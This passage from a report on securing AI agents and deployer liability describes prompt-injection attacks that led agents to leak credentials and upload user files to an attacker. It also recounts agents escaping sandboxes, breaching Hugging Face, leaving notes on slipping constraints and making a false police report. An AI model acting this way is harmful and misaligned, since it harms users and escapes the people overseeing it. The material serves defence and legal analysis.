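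A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape the container and take over the whole computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and code that takes it over still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

Virtual machines used to start slowly, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a small kind that starts in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job a new one. gVisor, a middle option between containers and virtual machines, puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel, which slows some programs. *SideKernel* (2026) warns against ranking every product by kernel separation. The sandbox built into Apple's computers shares the kernel but enforces detailed rules within it, so whether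 it is stronger or weaker than a virtual machine depends on the attack.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes all three approaches. In the company's web chat, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, has an operating-system sandbox on the user's machine. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic did not expect office workers to judge whether a technical command was safe.

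Anthropic found that the standard isolation software held up and that the failures came from parts Anthropic had built itself. For a small firm, who configured the isolation probably matters more than whether it uses a container or a virtual machine. Stronger isolation also makes activity harder to monitor. Some of Anthropic's business customers discovered that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

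### Approved network destinations

An allowlist is a list of the network destinations an agent may contact. Software outside the agent's control checks each outgoing connection and blocks any that is not on the list. This can stop data theft even after an attacker has hijacked the agent, because the agent still cannot send data to an unlisted destination.

In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the agent's user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped this.

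NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that strict network limits slowed testers down and made their attacks less reliable, because they could no longer connect directly to the agent's computer. But the testers still persuaded some agents to reveal secrets in the chat window, which the limits did not cover.

Data can also leak through an approved destination. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's own API key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the token issued to that user's session.

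Approving a network destination allows everything an agent can do there. An invoice agent's list of approved destinations might contain only the firm's mail server and its bank, but the mail server will deliver a message to anyone.

### Controls for an agent that works outside its sandbox

When the thief's email leads the invoice agent to request a payment, the request goes from an approved program to an approved destination. A sandbox would keep the agent out of the payroll folder but would not stop the payment, so the firm has to control the payment itself. Chu argues more generally that a control on one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack on another.

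**Spending limits** cap the loss, but only until someone notices it:

maximum loss = weekly limit × weeks until someone notices

Suppose a thief's account is in the firm's supplier records. Under the earlier limit of $30,000 a week, the firm could lose $120,000 if it checks its bank statement every four weeks, or $30,000 if it checks every week. The bank or a separate program has to enforce the limit. If it appears only in the agent's written instructions, a hijacker may be able to get the agent to ignore it.

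**Delays** give people time to discover a fraud. The firm could hold the first payment to any new or changed account for two working days and phone the supplier on the number already on file. A supplier with 30-day terms would hardly notice the wait. The delay achieves nothing if nobody makes the call, and it would not suit an agent that has to buy a plane ticket before the price changes.

**Reversible actions** let the firm correct a mistake. The firm can usually cancel a scheduled payment but may be unable to recover a completed transfer. The agent should therefore schedule payments and draft emails where it can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

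Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Such systems are needed because 40 per cent of the incidents and attacks with a known outcome in their study caused permanent harm. But no such system can undo a password leak.

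The six agencies say that an agent should not take high-impact actions without **human approval**, and that the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out an agent that pays bills unattended.

Requiring a person to approve every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The firm might continue to block the agent from editing supplier records, allow payments under $1,000 that match an order and go to a recorded account, and have the owner decide on everything else.

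### How carefully people approve requests

Claude Code originally asked for permission before most actions that could change something. Anthropic's post on containment reports that users approved about 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 per cent. These rates do not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when considering a whole piece of work.

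Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, testers saw an obviously dangerous command in place of one ordinary request. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

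The automated check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers missed. Adding the testers would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943. However, Anthropic was promoting the check, and testers in a practice environment have less to lose than an owner approving payments from the firm's account.

Sandboxing reduces approval fatigue by removing the need for most requests. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, approval requests fell by 84 per cent because the agent could work freely inside it. The invoice agent would benefit much less, since its important actions all take place outside the sandbox.

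Independent studies suggest that fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant running a day's errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. About a third of these people let the assistant buy unrequested $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass. The study took about 11 minutes on average, so they had little time to grow tired, and perhaps they approved the extras because they looked useful.

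Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A firm setting such rules should still choose "never" for actions it does not need.

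Human approval also depends on what the request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hostile note from a vendor leads it to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, and the request looks harmless.

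Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. A screen that repeated the user's original restriction and explained how the agent had made the file reduced this to 24 per cent, but the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92 to 86 per cent. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 per cent, and the difference between the log and the screen could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving people the facts in either form.

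Supervision can help with other kinds of deception too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, although they concentrated on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a small study that people often did not realise at the time that their attention had slipped, so a firm can't rely on its staff to report it.

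This evidence suggests that the invoice agent should send a few detailed approval requests rather than many brief ones. When a supplier's bank details appear to have changed, the owner should see the old and new account numbers and the email that prompted the change. The details should come from the firm's records, because a hijacked agent might write a reassuring summary.

### Planning for mistakes in the sandbox

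Very capable agents have escaped test environments, so a deployer should assume that an agent will find any misconfiguration in its sandbox. Even an agent that isn't hostile can do this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses a request. If the deployer blocks one payment tool but leaves the bank's website open, the agent may use the website.

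The deployer should test the sandbox from the inside before connecting real accounts, by trying to read a forbidden file and contact an unapproved address. It should keep logs where the agent cannot edit them, and leave no lasting secrets in the sandbox for an escaped agent to use. NVIDIA also recommends rebuilding the sandbox regularly, so old files and credentials don't build up, and requiring new approval each time an agent tries to cross a boundary, because an attacker could reuse an earlier approval.

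The protection also has to start before a project can run any commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run its own commands before the user had said whether to trust it.

### What a small firm can buy

The most useful controls for the invoice agent may already come with the firm's bank account. Many business accounts offer payment limits, alerts and approval by a second person, though the firm should confirm that these also cover payments made through the agent's connection. Some agent products include a sandbox that the firm only has to switch on, and Cowork's virtual machine needs little setup beyond choosing a folder. A firm with a programmer can also rent small virtual machines from services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, both listed in *SideKernel*.

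Building and maintaining a custom sandbox takes a specialist. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out a secure design for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers. An engineer has to choose the isolation software, remove unnecessary privileges and write the network rules. Even a built-in sandbox can need regular attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to configure it for each new capability.

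A small firm would also need a specialist to build a program that inspects what the agent sends to approved destinations, or one that holds unusual payments. The screen Hossain and colleagues tested is a research design. A five-person firm can get much of the same protection if the agent prepares payments and the owner releases them through the bank's own website, after checking any new account number by phone.

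## Whether a deployer is liable when an attacker or the agent itself does the harm

A small firm could ignore all these precautions and still owe nothing to a customer who paid a thief, because carelessness alone does not make a firm liable. The firm could argue that it had no duty to protect the customer from a stranger's crime, that the crime broke the causal link between its carelessness and the loss, and that negligence law does not compensate people who have lost only money. These defences are strongest when someone steals the agent's key and weakest when the agent acts without instructions.

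### A shooting at a house party

American courts generally hold that people have no duty to protect others from a third party's crime. Maine's highest court applied this rule strictly in July 2026 in *Zachary Wilson v. Elizabeth Gurney et al* (Hjelm, 2026). Elizabeth Gurney, 18, held a party while her mother, Holly, was away. Holly had allowed 10 to 15 guests, but as many as 100 came. Several uninvited people in ski masks sold or used cocaine in Elizabeth's bedroom, left when she asked, then sneaked back. Wilson, a guest, dragged one of them outside, and the man shot him several times. Wilson sued both Gurneys and lost without a trial, and the high court upheld that result.

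The court considered two exceptions to the general rule. One applies where the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. Innkeepers, for example, have such a relationship with their guests, as do some people in positions of trust with far more power than those who rely on them. The same court had earlier found a special relationship between a Catholic diocese and an altar boy, because the boy was under the diocese's daily control and the diocese knew that a priest was a danger to children. Wilson had no such relationship with his host, since he was at most a friend.

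The other exception applies where the defendant's own act exposed the victim to a high risk of crime. In Maine, the defendant must have helped bring the victim and the criminal together in a situation that gave the criminal an unusual opportunity or temptation, and must have known or had reason to know that this criminal was "peculiarly likely to commit intentional misconduct". The court had previously rejected a claim against a summer camp that gave campers and counsellors one another's contact details. A former counsellor later sexually assaulted a former camper, but the camp knew nothing about him that suggested a high enough risk. Elizabeth knew even less about the man who shot Wilson.

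### Three failures under the Maine rule

Suppose a thief copies the firm's mailbox token from an unprotected file and uses it to send the firm's customers a false account number. Much like the owner of the hunting camp in *Jones*, the firm failed to prevent a crime by someone it had never heard of. A customer suing the firm would probably lose in Maine. They would have a better chance in Pennsylvania, because *Dittman* did not require that the defendant had been warned about a particular thief.

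If the thief hijacks the invoice agent instead, the firm's own software writes and sends the false email. The customer can argue that the firm did more than fail to stop a crime, because it ran the system that did the harm. The firm would reply that the thief merely used its agent as a tool. Under Maine's test, the firm arguably brought the thief and the customer together by letting an agent that reads strangers' emails write to customers. But the firm still had no reason to suspect this thief, and the Maine court looks at the known character and past conduct of the person who did the harm. The customer would have to persuade the court to accept a well-known type of attacker in place of a known individual.

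Some deployers might fall under the special-relationship exception. For example, an accountant or lawyer who lets an agent access clients' money already owes those clients duties of trust. Maine also requires a great disparity of position and influence, which courts usually assess case by case.

The rule about third-party crime does not help a deployer whose agent acts without instructions, because there is no third party. If the invoice agent deletes a supplier's records to clear its backlog, a court would apply the ordinary test of whether the firm took reasonable care in running the agent.

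Wilson also claimed that Holly had negligently entrusted the house to her daughter. The trial judge held that entrustment claims cover movable property, not land, and Wilson failed to persuade the high court to extend them. A bank credential is neither land nor a physical object, so a defendant might similarly argue that entrustment claims don't cover it.

### When a thief's crime breaks the chain

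A firm that owed a duty could still argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier careless person of responsibility. The usual answer, from section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, is that a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Leaving a bank token in a shared folder is careless because somebody might steal it, so the firm could not escape liability by pointing to the theft. The same reasoning applies to a hijacker who makes the agent send out a false account number.

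The defence is stronger when the crime is of a different kind from the one the firm should have expected. Suppose the thief finds a customer's address in the mailbox, learns from another message that she is on holiday, and burgles her house. The firm should have expected fraud, but a court might decide that the burglary was too remote.

The customer also has to prove that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the loss, which is difficult if the precaution is weak. The ordinary approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested let most unsafe requests through. If it did no better with the invoice agent, a customer who complained only that the firm had no such prompt could lose, even if the firm was careless not to use one. The claim would be stronger if the customer could show that reasonable care required the more detailed screen, which stopped most unsafe requests. Courts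 do not decide individual cases on averages alone, but a firm's lawyers would cite them.

### Whether an agent's own act can break the chain

A firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming an agent that acted without instructions. Superseding causes are normally the acts of other people or extraordinary natural events, and an AI agent's actions are neither. Similarly, a factory owner whose machine malfunctions cannot treat the machine as an independent wrongdoer.

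Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to prohibit such defences, cited this as an example of an attempt to use one and reported no case in which one had succeeded.

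The bill became section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy, and took effect on 1 January 2026. The section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it applies to deployers as well as developers. Business groups had objected that courts might also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*, records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain available. The final law expressly allows defendants to present all three kinds of evidence.

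Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A firm sued in California cannot argue that its agent, rather than the firm, deleted the supplier's records. It can still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen that an agent told to clear a backlog would delete them, and if a judge accepts that argument, the supplier loses.

The law also does little for victims of theft or hijacking, because the firm can still blame the attacker. It does not cover every case in which an agent does the harm, either. If a customer sued Hugging Face for leaving credentials exposed before the July attack, section 1714.46 would not stop the company from blaming OpenAI's agents, because Hugging Face had not developed, modified or used them.

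### Losses that are only financial

The economic loss rule bars many negligence claims by people who have suffered no injury or property damage. In 2019 California's highest court applied it to businesses near a leaking gas-storage site in Los Angeles, which had lost customers when thousands of residents moved out. The businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company. Courts worry that one accident can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people, such as the businesses' own suppliers and the suppliers' employees, with no clear point at which to cut off liability.

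This reasoning is less persuasive when a hijacked agent sends 12 customers a false account number and three of them pay. The firm can identify the victims from its mailbox, and each lost a definite sum. Courts have made exceptions in comparable cases, including *Dittman* and the New York decision on the investment bank whose employee defrauded outsiders, but a customer in another state cannot rely on a court there to make one.

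The rule depends on the kind of loss, not who caused it, so it applies equally to a stolen key, a hijacking and an uninstructed action. The results can be odd: a customer who loses $30,000 to a thief may have no claim, while a neighbour could sue over $2,000 of smoke damage if the same firm's agent carelessly left a heater running. Victims of uninstructed action avoid the first two obstacles but still face this one. The person who lost a place in the gym class, for example, suffered no injury or property damage.

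### Abungu's proposal to relax foreseeability

Foreseeability affects whether a duty exists, whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. The result often depends on how the lawyers describe the harm. Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* gives the example of an agent that controls the devices in a home and causes a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep. The resident's lawyer would say that an agent with control of a stove could obviously turn it on at the wrong time. The developer's lawyer would describe the exact sequence of misread data and faulty steps, which nobody had seen before.

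Abungu wants courts to prefer a general description of the harm when they decide whether a developer owes a duty. Courts would treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Abungu would leave existing law unchanged where it already favours victims.

The justification rests on what Abungu calls "abstraction choices". Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over making systems that people can understand and predict. In Abungu's view, a company that makes this choice should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense.

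Other scholars would change a different part of the law or see less need for change. According to Abungu, Weil wants courts to take a broad view of foreseeability when they decide whether harm was too remote, while Herbosch thinks existing law is adequate if the general type of harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure how courts will apply the test, and judges might reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

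Developers may have less choice than Abungu supposes. Nobody knows how to build a fully predictable model that is as capable as today's best, so their alternative may be to release a much less useful model or none. Releasing an unpredictable product is still a choice, but that supports a duty to limit what the product can do more than a special rule about foreseeability.

The proposal would also let more weak claims survive the early stages of a lawsuit, when judges often dismiss cases for lack of a duty. Defendants who would eventually win might settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Abungu accepts some of this burden on defendants because the proposal gives injured people a chance to put their evidence before a jury. A victim could still lose at that stage, since the developer could argue again, on the question of remoteness, that the chain of events was unforeseeable.

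The argument is hard to extend to the small firm, which did not design the model and probably could not have obtained a more predictable one. A court could instead focus on the firm's decision to give an unpredictable system access to its mailbox and bank account. This would matter most when the agent acts without instructions, because hijacking is now so well documented that a customer hardly needs a relaxed test. But Abungu confines the proposal to personal injury, so it would leave the economic loss rule in place.

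### The legal response to the Hugging Face attack

In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents gave state officials and campaign groups a reason to bring that question to court.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, arguing that the company had been "on notice of the risks" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and that earlier tests had turned up disconnected monitoring systems. They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop prompting models to carry out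 advanced attacks in tests until it could show that the tests were under control. The letter was a warning, and no court had ordered OpenAI to comply.

On 29 September, a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first widely noticed lawsuit over the attack. LASST was not itself a victim. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" but said it was not taking action. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices if they have lost money or property themselves. It alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public on the attack. California's highest court accepted in 2023 that an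 organisation's diverted staff time can meet the loss requirement.

LASST argues that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. The requirement that the act be done "knowingly" makes a violation harder to prove than negligence. The agents described the attack as out of scope and unethical in some of their recorded reasoning, but it is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's reasoning as its company's knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST points out, as evidence of what OpenAI knew, that the company took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later.

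LASST cites section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. It wants an injunction and legal fees but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack and adds later incidents, including an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. No defendant had filed a response by the next day, when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared. This suit is mainly about whether companies may build such systems, so it is less relevant to deployers.

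### California's case

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. To support its argument that the harm was foreseeable, the state alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models behaved unpredictably, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

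In its nuisance claim, California argues that OpenAI's practices endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. The state does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim, and the economic loss rule does not limit the orders and penalties it seeks. It therefore avoids most of the obstacles that a customer of the invoice agent would face.

Smalley reports that the state wants OpenAI to end the alleged practices and return money that people or organisations lost because of them. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The civil penalties could be small by comparison. At $2,500 a violation, 80 losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000 if a court counted each as one violation. The total could be far larger if the court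 counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation.

OpenAI objected that California appeared to single it out, and called the problem a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It also pointed to its new framework for identifying and disclosing misbehaviour by agents. The comment about other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, although under *The T.J. Hooper* that may not be enough. The comment could also hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a company can hardly call a problem unexpected if every major competitor has identified it.

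News reports up to early December 2026 mentioned no ruling on the claims by LASST or California. Even a clear victory for either might have little bearing on ordinary deployers, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. A small firm that connects a commercial agent to its mailbox is only a deployer, and it usually has no record of previous escapes to alert it to the risk.

### The ruling that would settle the question

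A ruling against OpenAI could still help decide whether a company is responsible for what its agent does without instructions. A court would need a negligence case brought by an outsider to settle whether ordinary deployers are liable. The outsider could be, for example, a customer who paid a thief after receiving the invoice agent's email.

The customer would win on the law if a state's highest court held that a firm owes outsiders reasonable care when it lets an agent read strangers' messages and act on them, that this duty covers purely financial loss, and that a foreseeable hijacking does not end the firm's responsibility. The customer would lose on the law if the court held that the firm owed no duty without warning of a particular attacker. Either decision would bind only that state and leave open which precautions count as reasonable.

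A court might also leave such a change to the legislature. In *Wilson*, the Maine judges reasoned that a new duty for party hosts would affect everyone who owns, occupies or insures property in the state, and that the legislature was better placed to consider it. A duty to protect outsiders from hijacked agents would likewise affect nearly every business that uses agents.

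## Which security measures a court or regulator could expect before access is granted

If a court found that the small firm owed its customers a duty of care, it would then have to decide which precautions the firm should have taken before connecting the invoice agent to its mailbox and bank account. Neither American nor European law lists the precautions required for ordinary AI agents. But government agencies and industry groups have published detailed advice, and some older security laws apply to anyone who handles personal data or runs a financial business, whether a person or an agent does the work.

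### What governments advise, and whom they address

The fullest advice is the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, written for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It contains more than 100 recommended practices, grouped by stage. The design practices are mainly for developers, and the deployment and operation practices are for vendors and the organisations that run agents.

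The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and denying access to any agent not on it. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. Organisations should widen an agent's access in phases and reduce it after failures. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to its own logs.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why a single permission check is not enough. A company uses an agent to sort customer-support requests and adds another company's scheduling tool without reviewing the tool's privileges. An attacker takes over the tool. Because the agent relies on permission decisions made when it started, it can still use sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking every request, which for the invoice agent means checking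 each payment instead of approving the connection once.

When CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance, it told organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A five-person firm would find it harder to argue that this advice was only for larger organisations after August 2026, when the Australian Signals Directorate addressed its notice about the gym-booking agent to individuals and small businesses as well.

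NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US agency that writes technical standards, warns that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as people lending agents their own passwords. If the invoice agent logs in as the firm's owner, the bank's records will show that the owner made every payment. NIST wants each agent to have its own credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. It adds that businesses can already use existing standards to issue narrow, short-lived tokens. Separate credentials for consumers' agents are at an earlier stage.

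In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting access tokens from attackers. NIST had drafted them for government agencies and cloud providers, so they are more relevant to a connector's maker than to the small firm. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series with principles for systems that manage agents' identities.

NIST has not settled the technical details. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. A court could reasonably expect a firm to limit its agent's access, but should be slower to insist on one technical method.

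NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October with CISA and the National Security Agency, has a narrower audience. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers". The agencies recommend single-use computing environments, strict lists of approved network destinations and a fast way to stop an agent. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

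The practices concern actions an agent takes without instruction, and the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The practices might cover an invoice agent that decided by itself to pay a disputed bill, but they would not cover one that followed instructions in a thief's email, because the agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction. So a firm cannot rely on this document alone for advice on hijacking, although limiting the agent's access helps with both problems.

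NIST has also proposed control overlays, which are sets of security controls selected from its catalogue and adapted to a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 proposal included one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but NIST left the controls to later drafts. A final overlay would give a court something much closer to a checklist.

### Industry lists

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list covers the three ways the invoice agent can do harm. "Identity and privilege abuse" includes credential misuse, "agent goal hijack" covers hostile instructions, and "rogue agents" covers agents that depart from their intended job. The six cyber agencies recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling, working out in advance how a system could be attacked or fail.

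OWASP suggests ways to reduce each risk but does not say which of these measures a small firm must adopt. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published a more specialised guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Neither document has legal force, but each makes it harder for a company that builds or sells agents to claim it did not know about these risks.

### Binding rules that already reach agents

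The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a European firm whose agent reads customers' emails, because the emails contain personal data such as names and account numbers. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. The firm must consider the state of the art, the cost of a measure, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. These are close to the factors in Learned Hand's formula. The article mentions encryption and regular testing but not agents or tokens, so a regulator would have to apply its general wording to them. The GDPR does not apply to people who use an agent for purely personal purposes.

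The GDPR could help a victim more than American negligence law does. In a 2023 case over the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. An American customer would normally have to prove that the firm was careless. Under Article 82, people can also claim compensation for financial loss caused by a breach of the regulation. A private customer who paid the thief could argue that poor security had let someone misuse their details, but they would still have to show that the security failure caused the loss.

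New York's Part 500 cybersecurity regulation has more specific rules on access. It covers banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Section 500.7 requires them to limit each user's access to what the user's job requires and to review that access at least once a year. The regulation also restricts privileged accounts, which it defines to include accounts used by software. In October 2024 the department said that AI created no new requirements under Part 500, but that companies should use the existing ones to manage AI's risks.

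Some of the regulation fits AI agents badly. Its rule on multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in at least two ways, applies to individuals, which AI agents are not. If the invoice agent belonged to a five-person insurance broker in New York, the broker would be exempt from the rules on audit trails and penetration testing but would still have to comply with section 500.7.

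Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Under Article 26, companies that deploy these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the provider's manual warns against connecting the system to a public mailbox, the deployer could therefore be legally required to follow that warning.

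These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported. Even once they apply, an agent that only pays a firm's bills would probably not be high-risk.

### California's reporting gap

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

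OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and said it had contacted law enforcement. Even a report under the law would have gone to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considered it strong but the work was not finished. By contrast, Oregon gun owners normally have 72 hours to report a stolen gun, even if nobody has been hurt. A similar rule for agents could require a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, even during a test.

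Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agency's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The October practices do recommend that companies coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot use them to force a company to do either.

### Nine measures the documents have in common

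The table lists nine measures that recur in the government documents. The costs are rough judgements for a small firm that buys its agent and connectors and gives the agent one repetitive job. The evidence comes mostly from the experiments on permissions, sandboxes and human approval.

| Measure | Who recommends it | Cost to a small firm | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Six agencies; NIST post | Low: one more account, perhaps with a licence fee | Weak: little direct testing, though it helps in tracing an agent's actions |
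| Narrow scope | Six agencies; NIST key practices; NIST post | Low for one job, much higher for a general assistant | Strong in simulations, uncertain in real organisations |
| Short-lived credentials | Six agencies; NIST post | Low if the bank or connector offers them | Clear benefit after theft, little during a hijacking |
| Secrets kept from the model | Six agencies and NIST post, both indirectly | Low if built in, otherwise needs a specialist | Moderate against leaks, weak against hijacking |
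| Restricted network | Six agencies; NIST key practices | Low if built in, high if the firm builds it | Moderate: it slows attackers, but data can leave through approved destinations |
| Approval for irreversible acts | Six agencies; NIST post, with a warning about overuse | A few minutes for each decision | Mixed: people miss many unsafe requests, but fewer when they see the details |
| Logs the agent cannot change | Six agencies; NIST key practices on keeping evidence | Low | Weak for prevention, useful for investigation |
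| Quick revocation | Six agencies; NIST key practices | Low: written steps and an occasional drill | Little direct testing, and it works only after someone notices a problem |
| Testing before launch | Six agencies; NIST key practices | A few hours, repeated after major changes | Indirect: tests find flaws, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent |

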